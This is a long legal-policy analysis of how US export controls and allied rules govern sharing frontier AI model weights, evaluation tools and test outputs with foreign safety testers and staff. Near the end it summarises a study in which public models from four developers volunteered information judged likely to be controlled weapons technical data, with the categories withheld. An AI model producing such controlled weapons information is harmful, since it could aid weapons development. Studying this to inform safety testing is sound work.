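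Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) explains that the State Department must approve every onward transfer by the recipient, even to someone else in Canada. An exporter that knows the item will go to an unregistered user or a third country needs a licence before sending it. FindLaw's *Canadian exemptions* indicates that the exporter needs this licence even if the Canadian buyer will first build the item into something else. The exporter must also record what it sent, to whom, when and how, as the ITAR require for exemptions generally.

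The United States has cut this exemption back before. In April 1999, the State Department announced that it was removing several items from it, citing unauthorised exports and reexports. Canada agreed that October to improve its own controls, and Washington significantly widened the exemption again in 2001.

The exemption could cover weights only if the State Department put them on the Munitions List and left them out of the supplement that lists exclusions. Evaluation tools that contain technical data could qualify now, but only if the data is unclassified and not excluded by the supplement.

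### Australia and the United Kingdom

The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom is section 126.7 of the ITAR. The State Department introduced it as an interim rule in August 2024 (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2024) and published the final version on 30 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It covers exports, later transfers and defence services, including classified ones, as long as they stay within Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

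Everyone involved must qualify under eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*. National government departments and agencies of the three countries qualify automatically. American companies must have registered with the State Department's export-licensing office. Other British and Australian organisations must become "Authorised Users", which means accepting a set of conditions, passing their own government's vetting and appearing on a list the State Department publishes.

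The British institute is part of a national government department, so it should qualify without joining the list of Authorised Users. The American lab might not qualify, because registration is meant for companies that make or export defence articles, and a company that sells a general-purpose model may never have had a reason to register. A private contractor that held the files for the institute would probably have to be an Authorised User.

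If a tester from the institute visits California, the exemption may cover what the lab shows her, because the recipient is her department and the exemption includes transfers inside the United States. It doesn't appear to cover a British engineer employed by the lab, who is neither a government department nor an Authorised User.

Many of the obstacles are in the Excluded Technology List, which the December rule left unchanged. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126—Excluded Technology List* shows that the list excludes most missile technology, nuclear-weapons articles, and chemical and biological agents, along with directly related technical data. If the answers to a test about a nerve agent are technical data, the lab therefore needs a licence to give them to the institute. An unclassified cyber test is more likely to qualify for the exemption, because most of the entries for military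 electronics and information security exclude only classified items.

The list also excludes everything in Category XXI, the part of the Munitions List for articles that the State Department has decided to control but has not yet described in an entry. The department can make an exception in its written decision on a particular article. Category XXI would be the obvious place for a model that officials wanted to control quickly, and unless they included that exception, Britain and Australia could not receive the model under section 126.7.

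The exemption also has a value limit, tied to the amounts above which the department had to notify Congress of a sale. Congress ended those notifications for transfers under this exemption in its fiscal 2026 defence act, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the limit was still in the regulation in June. A lab would have to decide what a copy of its weights is worth, and a figure based on the cost of training might well exceed the limit.

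An exporter using section 126.7 has to put the usual warning about onward transfers on its paperwork and keep the usual records, but the buyer doesn't have to sign a non-transfer certificate. Under the conditions for Authorised Users, American control also covers defence articles made from American technical data. Authorised Users can send these articles to another eligible party in the three countries, but need the State Department's authorisation to send them anywhere else. If weights were technical data, a fine-tuned model might count as one of these articles.

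A company loses the exemption when it comes off the list, and its trading partners are responsible for noticing that it has. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* also identifies suspension of the whole licence-free arrangement as a political risk that the three governments have to manage.

To bring model weights under section 126.7, the State Department would have to either list them in a category that the exemption covers or declare them eligible in a Category XXI decision. The lab would also have to register. To bring in evaluation tools concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the department would have to narrow the list of items excluded from the exemption.

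### Colleagues with other nationalities

Even when the institute has permission to receive technical data, some of its staff may still be barred from reading it, because the ITAR count every citizenship a person has held. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) addressed this by creating the clearance-and-screening route in section 126.18 for foreign employers that could not use an existing exemption for dual and third-country nationals.

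The simplest exemption, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, covers regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They must be in one of those countries or the United States and usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The employer can't permanently transfer hardware to them. A South Korean at the institute would not qualify, although the EAR's equivalent provision for close partners includes South Korea.

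Where domestic law prevents an employer from applying that nationality list, the employer can rely on a security clearance from the host government or screen staff itself. The screening resembles the EAR's check on "substantive contacts", including the non-disclosure agreement, but covers ties to countries that the ITAR proscribe. The employer must have a written security plan and keep the screening records for five years. It must show the plan and records to the State Department on request for law-enforcement purposes.

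The Iranian-born Canadian in the London office could therefore see unclassified technical data if the British government cleared him, or if his employer found no substantive contacts with Iran. Without a clearance, such contacts would create a presumption that he was a diversion risk, and only the State Department could set that presumption aside.

A separate, narrower rule for classified material covers Australian and British citizens with another nationality who work for a party eligible under section 126.7 and hold a clearance equivalent to the American "secret" level or higher.

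Section 126.18 lets an employer share with its staff only what a licence or another exemption already allows it to hold, and their access ends when that authority does. The section's wording could already cover weights or evaluation tools that the State Department classed as defence articles, but the institute would still need permission to hold them. Even then, an American lab couldn't use the section for its own foreign staff in San Francisco.

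### Other allies and faster licences

France and Japan have no exemption equivalent to section 126.7 of the ITAR. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President can exempt another country from ITAR licensing only after concluding a binding agreement that requires the country to adopt export controls "at least comparable" to American ones. The President must also certify this to two congressional committees at least 30 days before granting the exemption.

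A separate exemption covers transfers under cooperative armaments agreements with any government. These agreements can include research, testing and evaluation, but the Congressional Research Service describes them as partnerships with the Defense Department. A model-testing agreement between AISI and CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, would not qualify by itself.

For items that no exemption covers, Congress has required faster licensing for Australia, Britain and Canada. The deadline is 30 days for exports under government-to-government agreements and 45 days for other applications. According to the Federal Register notice, the department took an average of 16.6 days to process the British and Australian requests that the excluded list would have kept out of the exemption. That is about a seventh of a four-month lead in AI and much shorter than the overall average of 62 days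 under the EAR. But those requests were for familiar kinds of military equipment, and a first application for a frontier model would probably take longer.

The State Department is also shrinking the list of things that need an exemption. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026) reports that in September the department moved some uncrewed underwater vehicles off the Munitions List and confirmed that exemptions don't override its bans on transfers to proscribed countries. National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department proposed to clarify that a general description of a system is not technical data if it doesn't reveal how the system works or its performance requirements. That could help researchers discuss a defence-related AI system in broad terms, but it wouldn't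 help much with a test that depends on the details.

### How well the AUKUS exemption has worked

The community of Authorised Users opened on 2 September 2024, according to the British government's *AUKUS* page. By the end of 2025 it had more than 700 British and Australian members. The State Department compared three months of licence requests for the two countries with the excluded list and estimated that the list would have blocked about 18 percent of them.

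This figure counts licence requests regardless of their value, so it does not measure the share of trade that still needs a licence. One request for submarine technology may matter more than a hundred for spare parts. The figure also excludes transfers for which companies had already stopped requesting licences. The department's notice does not state how much trade now moves under the exemption.

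The share of Australia's defence trade with the United States that the ITAR exemption covers must be fairly small. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of that trade took place through government-to-government sales, which the ITAR don't govern. The department told the Congressional Research Service in January 2026 that it was not changing the process for those sales.

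British companies have been less impressed than their government. Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025) quotes Fred Thomas, a member of the House of Commons Defence Committee, summarising what they told him: "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything." Industry groups have asked the State Department to take items off the excluded list. In the same publication's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025), a researcher named Corben complained that trade controls can determine whether an Australian technician may even look at a piece of technology.

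The State Department made few concessions on the list in its final rule. It noted that two critics had called the list burdensome without giving examples, and it rejected several detailed requests to narrow entries. It said the three countries' lists could not match perfectly because their underlying control lists differ. The department declined to seek more public comments for now, but it will review its own list every year for the first five years.

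For small companies, though, enrolment may be a bigger problem than the list. One commenter described it as burdensome, slow and inconsistent between countries, and the department replied that it had already simplified the process. The Defence Committee's *8th Report* (April 2026) found that British companies, particularly smaller ones, needed to make more use of the export-control reforms. A company with eligible goods doesn't benefit if its supplier hasn't enrolled.

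The committee also said AUKUS's work on advanced technologies was "rapidly losing credibility" and wanted plans to admit more partners to that work put on hold. It asked the British government to produce a plan within six months to let security clearances carry over between the three countries. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Sophia Gaston called politics both the biggest help and the biggest obstacle to further progress, and also pointed to cultural factors. Even Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who signed the December rule, has told senators that a web of regulatory barriers is hindering AUKUS, according to Defense Daily's *State Dept*.

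AISI would avoid the enrolment problem because it is a government body. The exclusions would still affect it, because its most sensitive tests concern several of the excluded technologies.

### The Commerce Department's easing for Australia and Britain

The Commerce Department removed many licence requirements for dual-use items going to Australia and Britain, rather than setting up a community of approved users. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS Announces First Pillar II Signature Project* dates this reform to April 2024. Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade With Australia* (2026) adds that the department made more licence exceptions available and narrowed some restrictions on end uses and end users. The department now treats the two countries largely as it treats Canada.

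The exemption covers foreign employees as well as foreign recipients, because a release to a British engineer needs no licence if the technology could go to Britain without one. There is no approved list to join, and the permission lasts until BIS changes the rules. The exporter must still keep its ordinary records for five years and check for prohibited users and uses.

The easing does not apply to items that BIS controls for every destination, as it did with model weights under 4E091. For weights to benefit, BIS would have to list them under a reason for control that no longer requires a licence for Britain. Evaluation tools that contain listed technology may already benefit.

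### Four licence exceptions

If a licence requirement remains, an exporter can look for an exception. Whether one is available depends largely on why BIS controls the item. BIS's *Control Policy* lists the possible reasons, which include national security and regional stability.

The Strategic Trade Authorization exception, in section 740.20 of the EAR, covers many items for close partners in Country Group A:5 and fewer for a second group of countries. It does not cover missile technology or items whose control-list entries exclude its use. The exporter must tell the recipient the item's classification number and obtain a signed statement accepting the conditions, including limits on reexport and a duty to show records to the US government. For a release to a foreign employee, a written notice about further disclosure is enough. BIS could make weights eligible by listing them for a reason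 the exception covers and not excluding its use in their entry. Exporters can already use the exception for tooling that contains listed technology if that technology is eligible.

The exception for technology and software under restriction, in section 740.6, covers more countries but fewer items. It applies only to items that BIS controls solely for national-security reasons and whose control-list entry expressly allows the exception. The recipient must promise in writing not to release the technology to nationals of countries such as China and Russia, or send certain products made directly from it to those countries, without authorisation. An institute with Chinese staff might find that promise harder to keep than the terms of section 126.18. For the exception to cover weights or tooling, BIS would have to control them solely for national-security reasons, under a new entry that allows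 the exception. BIS should also explain whether a model's answers, or a second model trained on them, count as products made directly from the original model.

The government-use exception, in section 740.11, looks closest to the institute's needs. Its provision for allies lets exporters send all but a list of sensitive items to agencies of cooperating governments, including Britain's, for official use in those governments' territory. BIS would have to keep weights and test material off that list, and might also have to define official use so that the institute knew whether it could fine-tune the model or work on it with a university.

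BIS added the exception for countries with equivalent controls, section 740.24, in September 2024, when it restricted quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking technology worldwide. An official table lists which items can go to which countries, so an ally may qualify for one technology and not another. For the exception to cover weights or evaluation tools, the United States would have to control them, the ally would need a matching control in its own law, and the table would have to list them for that country. This would give the UK a reason to control weights itself, which may appeal more to the American government than to a British government that wants its researchers to use them freely.

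| Permission | Could it cover a British engineer employed by a lab in California? |
|---|---|
| ITAR 126.5 | No, because it is only for Canada |
| ITAR 126.7 | Apparently not, because she is not an eligible party |
| ITAR 126.18 | No, because it is only for employers abroad |
| EAR easing for Australia and Britain | Yes, where the technology no longer needs a licence for Britain |
| Strategic Trade Authorization | Yes, with a written notice |
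| Technology and software under restriction | Yes, with her written promise |
| Government use | No, because she does not work for a government agency |
| Equivalent controls | Yes, if Britain qualifies for that technology |

Under the EAR, anyone using any of the four exceptions must keep records for five years. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any of the exceptions without notice, so an institute that relied on one for a long testing programme would risk having it changed or withdrawn partway through. An individual licence, which has a fixed term, reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

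The exceptions would probably not have helped the British institute in June 2026 either. They mostly lift Commerce Control List requirements, but the letter to Anthropic was based partly on the rule about foreign military intelligence, which ordinary exceptions for allies don't override. The Commerce Department could have exempted allied governments in the letter, much as it exempted a group of American organisations and their foreign staff two weeks later.

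## Allied states' own rules on foreign persons

The American exemptions cover what Americans send to their allies. When an ally makes something that foreigners want to see, such as a test tool written by AISI's staff or the weights of a model trained in Paris, the law of the maker's country applies first. Australia's rules depend mainly on the recipient's nationality, while Britain's and the EU's depend on the recipient's location. Japan's rules depend on whom the recipient answers to and who pays them, and Canada's depend on whether the government has registered or exempted them.

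### Australia

Australia's rule is the closest to the American one. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Guidance and Examples* (2024), the change took effect on 1 September 2024, and criminal penalties applied from 1 March 2025. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine or both.

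The amended *Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2012) treats everyone as a foreign person except Australian citizens, permanent residents, government bodies and companies incorporated in Australia. "Supply" includes giving someone access to technology, even if that person is the company's own employee. An AI company in Sydney would therefore need a permit before showing listed technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff, unless an exception applied.

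The largest exception covers citizens and permanent residents of 31 countries named in the Federal Register of Legislation (2024). They include Australia's four Five Eyes partners, 21 of the EU's 27 members, Japan, South Korea, India and Argentina. A French or Japanese engineer in Sydney can usually see listed technology without a permit.

One tie to a listed country is enough to qualify for the exception, and having another nationality does not disqualify someone. The Iranian-born Canadian whom the ITAR still treats as Iranian would count as Canadian under the Australian Act, even if she had kept her Iranian passport. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Canada would also qualify. This is generous to immigrants, but it has the same weakness as the EAR's latest-nationality test.

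People from unlisted countries can qualify if they hold the required kind of security clearance from any Five Eyes government. An exception also covers technology that Australian public servants supply or receive in the course of their duties, so a government testing body in Canberra would rarely need a permit to show its own tools to a visitor.

None of these exceptions covers technology on a separate excluded list, which includes goods and technology that could help make chemical or biological weapons (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). A company with a test about nerve agents might therefore need a permit to show the answers even to a British visitor. The department decides whether to grant a permit using three criteria instead of the usual twelve: the effect on Australia's military position, the risk that the technology will reach a dangerous country or organisation, and the harm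 that a refusal would do to Australian research and industry.

Australian law also applies to some technology after it leaves the country. If an Australian company lawfully sends a missile design to a firm overseas, and an employee there shows it to a visitor from a third country, the employee may commit an offence under Australian law. The rule for dual-use technology is much less strict than the American one. It covers only items on two lists of especially sensitive technology, and it exempts any second supply that takes place in, from or to one of the 31 countries. So AISI could usually show an Australian dual-use tool to any of its staff in London without the Australian government's permission.

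Australia's export control list, the Defence and Strategic Goods List (DSGL), does not include model weights. In April 2026, *The DSGL*, a presentation by two Australian Department of Defence officials (de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan, 2026), described proposed changes to the list that included new controls on chips with AI applications and on quantum-computing parts, but none on models. The department expected the changes to take effect within 12 to 18 months (Australian Department of Defence, *Defence and Strategic Goods List*, 2026), so even the chip controls may not arrive until 2027.

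If Australia listed weights, it would have to choose whether to class them as technology or software, as BIS did. The Act exempts technology that comes from research meant for publication, but it has no matching exemption for software. A university that trained a model openly might therefore lose the research exemption if the government classed the weights as software.

### Britain

British export controls depend mainly on where the recipient is. A company needs a licence to send listed technology out of the country, whether by post or by email. The law firm Fieldfisher says a British company can store controlled technology on a server anywhere without a licence, provided that only people in the UK can access it. It adds that an employee who opens the file while abroad needs a licence, even if she does not intend to show it to anyone.

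A Chinese engineer can therefore read a controlled file in a London office without an export taking place, but a British colleague who opens the same file on a business trip to Madrid is exporting it. Similarly, AISI's staff can share their own tools with each other in the UK regardless of nationality, but a tester who logs in from a conference in Seoul may need a licence.

According to the UK government, transferring software or technology within the UK requires permission if it is related to weapons of mass destruction. Edinburgh Napier University tells its researchers that they need this permission only if they know the final use is connected with such weapons outside the UK. An honest safety test would not normally meet that condition, even if it concerned a nerve agent, because its purpose is to prevent the weapon. The condition would matter if the institute learned that a visitor's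 employer had a weapons programme.

Unlike the United States, Britain generally does not control its technology once it has left the country. Under the UK's dual-use rules, a British person outside the UK needs no licence to transfer technology unless the technology is for weapons of mass destruction. The original licence may still restrict what the recipient can do.

The UK does consider nationality in its visa rules. Under the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), foreign postgraduates and researchers in certain sensitive subjects must get a certificate before they apply for a visa. The scheme has covered researchers since 2021. It exempts nationals of EU countries, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and a few other states. Officials consider what the applicant will study or research and where the knowledge might end up.

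ATAS partly fills the gap left by the location rule, but it is a check on entry and, unlike an American deemed-export licence, does not keep applying as a researcher moves between projects. It was designed for academic research, so many engineering jobs at an AI company may fall outside it. Someone who already has the right to live in Britain needs no certificate.

### The European Union

The EU's common rules are in Regulation 2021/821, which controls dual-use items leaving the customs territory. Exporting includes electronically sending software or technology outside the EU, or making it available electronically to people there. The regulation has no general rule on foreign nationals inside the EU. A lab in Paris can show listed technology to a Chinese employee without an export authorisation. It can normally send listed technology to Berlin without one too, except for a short list of the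 most sensitive items.

The regulation's rules on technical assistance cover some conversations inside the EU. An EU company may need authorisation to help a temporary visitor who resides outside the EU if the assistance concerns listed items and the authorities have told the company that the items may be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. The test is still where the visitor lives, so the rules could apply to a French citizen who lives in Dubai but not to a Chinese citizen who lives in Lyon.

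A general EU authorisation covers exports of most items on the EU's common control list to nine destinations, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein) and the United States. When the European Commission updated the list in September 2025, it added quantum computers and chipmaking equipment but not model weights. Member states can add national controls, so a lab would also have to check the law of the country it is in.

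### Japan

Japan controls transfers out of the country and transfers from a "resident" to a "non-resident" anywhere, including inside Japan. Both terms have different meanings in American law. Under guidance for universities from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), a foreigner becomes a resident by working at an office in Japan or staying for six months. A Japanese citizen who leaves to work at an office abroad becomes a non-resident. A foreign government employee who is in Japan on that government's business remains a non-resident, so the British tester would be a non-resident while visiting Tokyo.

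This used to leave a large gap. A foreign engineer became a resident on joining a Japanese company, and his colleagues could show him controlled technology freely, even if he was still working for someone overseas. In November 2021 the ministry issued what it called a clarification, in force from 1 May 2022, which treats three kinds of residents as non-residents because of their foreign ties.

- A person under contract to a foreign company, university or government, and bound to follow its orders. A professor in Tokyo with a second post at a foreign university is the ministry's standard example.
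- A person who gets a large benefit from a foreign government, meaning a quarter or more of his annual income. This can include a student on a foreign government's scholarship.
- A person acting in Japan on a foreign government's instructions or requests.

If a recipient of any nationality fits one of these descriptions, their employer needs a licence for transfers that would need one if the recipient were abroad. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance* (2021), a handout for new university staff, asks everyone who might see controlled technology to complete the check, including Japanese citizens. It adds that someone who fits a description is not necessarily a security concern.

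The rule also makes no exception for allies. A Japanese researcher with a second job at Stanford is in the same position as one with a second job in Beijing, unless the two employers agree that the Japanese one's orders take priority. Another exception covers people whose employers belong to the same corporate group, so working for both the Tokyo and San Francisco offices of an AI company would not usually mean that an engineer needs a licence.

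The check's main weakness is its reliance on self-reporting. An employer can ask a new recruit to sign a declaration and does not have to investigate whether it is true. If the recruit lies and nothing else has alerted the employer, the employer commits no offence by showing him the technology. A spy would presumably sign, so the check is better suited to honest people with divided obligations, whom a nationality test often misses. A refusal to sign is at least a warning that something may be wrong.

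Joint research between Japanese companies creates another gap. One company generally does not have to check the other's employees, because the law treats the transfer as one between the companies. A Japanese institute that shared an evaluation tool with a domestic contractor could therefore leave the contractor to check its own staff. The institute would still have to consider a university student working on the project, because she is not her university's employee.

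Japan's definition of technology includes computer programs, so whether model weights are technology or software matters less there than in America. Control depends on whether the weights relate to something on the control list. METI's guidance lists fields that need particular care, from nuclear physics to simulation software, but it does not mention AI models.

### Canada

Canada has the most restrictive domestic system of the five, though it covers mostly military items. After the United States cut back Canada's ITAR exemption in 1999, the Canadian government tightened its own rules, and the Controlled Goods Program followed in 2001. In Canada, only registered or exempt persons may examine, possess or transfer controlled goods, which include technical data as well as equipment.

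In Canada, a registered company must assess each employee who needs access, on matters such as criminal record and work history. It can assess Canadian citizens and permanent residents itself, but must apply to the government for an individual exemption for each temporary foreign worker or visitor. Who carries out the check therefore depends on the person's immigration status, although the check itself is of the individual. There is no general exception for allies, so a British engineer on a work permit in Toronto would go through the government's process.

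Canada's ordinary export controls cover dual-use technology outside the programme and apply when it leaves the country. Most items can go to the United States without a permit. A commercial AI company whose model contains no military design data would probably have nothing to register, so the programme would affect it only if a customer or a test brought in controlled data.

### The five systems compared

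None of the five is known to have added an entry for general-purpose model weights in 2025 or 2026. An institute that built its own model could therefore usually share the weights with foreigners under its country's law, subject to the rules on weapons and other prohibited uses. The table shows how the rules would apply to listed technology.

| | What triggers control | Does nationality count? | Are allies excepted? | Are weights listed? |
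|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Supply abroad, or to a foreign person in Australia; some resupply overseas | Yes, but permanent residence or a clearance can replace it | Yes, 31 countries for supplies inside Australia, with excluded items | No; new controls on AI chips proposed |
| United Kingdom | Transfer abroad; inside the country, known use in weapons of mass destruction overseas | Not for export licences; yes for ATAS | Open general licences for many exports; ATAS exempts many allied nationals | No known entry |
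| Japan | Transfer abroad, to a non-resident, or to a resident under strong foreign influence | No | Not from the influence test | No known entry |
| European Union | Transfer out of the customs territory; some help to visitors | No general rule | General authorisation for most items to close partners | No known entry in the common list |
| Canada | Access to controlled goods without registration or exemption; export | Citizenship or permanent residence affects who does the check | Most exports to the US need no permit; no general exception for access | No known entry |

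Whether a tester's colleague may see a tool depends on which allied country they work in. A Chinese engineer with no clearance could see a listed dual-use tool at a company in London or Paris, but he would need a permit in Sydney. In Tokyo, whether he needed one would depend on his contracts and income.

### A London tool and a French colleague

Suppose AISI builds a test tool in London using technology from an American lab. The technology is on the Commerce Control List and makes up 40 percent of the tool's value. That is above the 25 percent limit, so the tool is subject to the EAR. One of the institute's permanent staff is a French citizen, and her manager wants to show her the tool.

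British law does not require a licence because she is in London, nothing has left the country and nobody intends to build a weapon. French and EU law do not apply because the tool has not been in France.

Under American law, showing her the tool is a deemed reexport to France. Even if the technology needs an individual licence for France, the EAR's provision for close partners' nationals should cover her, as long as the institute was authorised to hold the technology. In the simplest case, then, the American rule adds some paperwork but doesn't stop her from seeing the tool.

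Now suppose she was born in Iran and has kept her Iranian citizenship. British law still requires no licence. Under American law, her second citizenship excludes her from the close-partner provision. If the technology needs an individual licence for France, she therefore needs a British security clearance, or the institute has to screen her for contacts with Iran.

If she instead works for the French government and is visiting London for a week, the provisions for employees do not apply, and the institute may need an American licence before it shows her anything. British law lets her look at the tool in London, but if the tool is on a British control list, sending her home with a copy would be an export, and so would giving her a login that opened its controlled files from Paris. Once she had the files in Paris, EU law would let her pass most of them to a colleague in Berlin, but American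 law would still apply to that transfer.

### Equality law

The second version of this case, in which the colleague is also Iranian, puts the institute at risk under British employment law. Under the Equality Act 2010, race includes nationality and national origins. An employer that takes someone off a project because she is Iranian may have directly discriminated against her, and a good business reason is generally not a defence to direct race discrimination.

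The Act allows some discrimination by nationality when British legislation requires it, but this exception does not cover American regulations. A separate exception permits proportionate action to safeguard national security. The institute could argue that protecting a sensitive test qualifies, and a tribunal might well agree that the aim is legitimate. The institute would find it harder to show that excluding her was proportionate if a security clearance would have satisfied the American rule.

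The safest course is probably to require the same clearance of everyone who works on the tool, whatever their nationality. This takes longer and costs more than checking passports, and some British staff would need a clearance that American law does not require of them. But the institute would then choose people by individual assessment. Screening for contacts is weaker protection, because the institute might screen only employees with a second passport, and the screening will tend to count against people with family in an embargoed country. An employer can justify such an indirect effect if the check is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

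Employers in other allied states have also faced conflicts between US export controls and anti-discrimination law. In Australia, defence contractors including Boeing and Raytheon have obtained temporary exemptions from anti-discrimination law to follow the ITAR's nationality rules. In the EU, free-movement law bars most employers from favouring one member state's citizens over another's, so a French lab would need a strong justification to give its French staff access to an American tool while denying it to Romanian staff. Canadian human-rights law also restricts discrimination based on national origin.

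The American rules on employees abroad make some allowance for local discrimination law by accepting a clearance or a check on contacts, but the June 2026 letter to Anthropic made none. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreign persons, a London company with one American employee would have had to refuse Fable 5 to its British staff while letting the American use it, even though British law forbids treating staff differently because of nationality.

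## Evaluation tools, test outputs and safety research

Most real test tools contain no listed technology, unlike the London tool in the last example. But a few do, and running a test can produce new controlled information.

### The parts of a test

A test needs software that puts questions to a model, lets it use tools such as a code editor, and scores what it does. AISI's Inspect does this, and anyone can download it. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the EAR do not apply to unclassified software that is available to the public with no limits on passing it on, apart from some encryption software and files for making guns. An American lab could therefore give Inspect to a colleague of any nationality. If the lab wrote its own version and kept it private, the exclusion wouldn't apply, but general test software matches no entry on the Commerce Control List and would probably be EAR99.

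Developers often keep question sets private because a model's score is meaningless if it has trained on the questions. Even when unpublished, a list of coding problems is not technology for any listed item, though other questions may be. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a dataset may be technical data, regardless of file type, if it reflects the performance specifications of a weapon on the Munitions List. A question can also reveal part of its answer. For example, a question about why a step in making a toxin fails above a certain temperature tells the reader that the step fails there.

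In many cyber tests, the model tries to break into a simulated network of ordinary computers with weaknesses planted in them. The EAR list software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run an intruder's commands. They also list technology for developing such programs. A simulated network that comes with a worked solution, including the attack tools, therefore needs more care than the network alone. BIS has made some allowance for defenders. The technology control does not cover reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, and a licence exception allows many cybersecurity items to be exported to allies. A copy of a real military network might fall under the ITAR.

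Expert grading guides for biological and chemical tasks are more sensitive, because they record the mistakes to avoid as well as the right answers. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives ricin and the Nipah virus as examples of agents for which proprietary production information counts as "technology" under the EAR. Information about agents designed or modified for military use counts as "technical data" under the ITAR.

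This difference can greatly affect how soon the British institute receives a document. Under the EAR, certain biological technology needs no licence for the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports, so AISI could often receive a guide on ricin straight away. A guide on weaponised anthrax would have to wait for State Department approval because the ITAR exemptions exclude biological agents.

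| Part of a test | Likely status in US law | Can an American lab give it to AISI without an individual licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Published test software | Outside the EAR | Yes |
| Private question set | EAR99, unless the questions reveal listed technology or technical data | Usually |
| Simulated network | EAR99, unless it includes listed attack tools or copies a military system | Usually, sometimes under an exception |
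| Biological or chemical grading guide | Often EAR technology, sometimes ITAR technical data | Often under the EAR, but generally not under the ITAR |
| Record of a model's answers | Depends on each answer | Depends on each answer |

### When an answer is controlled technology

Nobody can classify the record of a test until the model has answered. The Law Reform Institute, an American legal research group, argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that a model's answer can be technology under the EAR or technical data under the ITAR. Both definitions depend on what the information is for, not on whether an engineer wrote it, someone photocopied it from a blueprint or a model generated it.

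The group tested this with an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items belonged on the Munitions List. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapon, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model responded in at least one category with information they judged likely to be technical data.

The group has withheld the categories to avoid providing a guide to getting round the ITAR. This precaution is sensible, but it stops outsiders from checking the classifications. The group also didn't build anything to test whether the answers were accurate. This leaves a gap in the argument, because instructions that don't work are hard to describe as information someone needs to make a weapon.

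An American tester in San Francisco who gets such an answer does not export it until she shows the transcript to a British colleague. If a British tester in London logs in and types the same question, the answer goes directly to Britain, and the group regards the company as the exporter because the company deployed the model and decided who could use it. Civil liability under export law does not require intent, so a company is not automatically excused when a user tricks its model. This creates a difficulty for companies that invite users to try.

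Grading test outputs can make them more sensitive. A raw transcript might contain nine wrong ways to make a toxin and one right way, and a reader who couldn't tell them apart would gain little. Once an expert has marked the answers, the transcript shows which one works.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order contains a partial reply. BIS's view that potential access is not a release would also cover answers that a model hasn't yet given. This is a good argument against requiring a licence for a whole model because of what it might produce, but it doesn't help a company whose model has already shown a controlled answer to a foreign person.

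A broader reply is that models mostly repeat what is already public, and Just Security accepts that this will put many answers outside the controls. But a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one user doesn't in itself make it public. Testers can't easily tell whether an answer only repeats public information, because classifying technical information can take an expert hours.

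American testers must also consider the EAR's ban on knowingly helping a biological weapons programme without a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that getting a model to describe such work during an honest safety test shouldn't count as help. That must be right, but they want BIS to confirm it, because researchers who risk prison may not want to rely on an unconfirmed interpretation.

### Nuclear information

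The law on nuclear weapons is stricter, and under it an American without a clearance has no more right to receive restricted data than a Briton does. The Atomic Energy Act defines restricted data as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to mark it.

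On the government's reading, a model's answer about bomb design could therefore be secret as soon as it appeared, even if the model derived it from public physics. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows the Act to cover information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided the question.

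A private lab would struggle to run such a test alone. Its staff can't be sure an answer is correct without knowing the classified answer, and a grader who knows it may not be allowed to tell them. The practical solution is for a government body with cleared staff to write the questions and mark the answers. A 1958 agreement lets the American and British governments exchange some nuclear-weapons information, but working for the British government does not by itself entitle an AI tester to see it.

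Unclassified nuclear technology also has separate rules. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that the Energy Department regulates exports of technology for producing special nuclear material, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates exports of certain reactor equipment. Where either agency has exclusive control, the EAR don't apply, and neither do their licence exceptions for allies.

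### Two exclusions for researchers

Safety researchers rely on two exclusions from the EAR, one for published information and one for the results of fundamental research. An author can publish by posting a paper on a public website or presenting it at an open conference. The exclusion for published information also covers an unpublished manuscript that an author sends to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, as long as she intends the information to become public if the journal accepts it.

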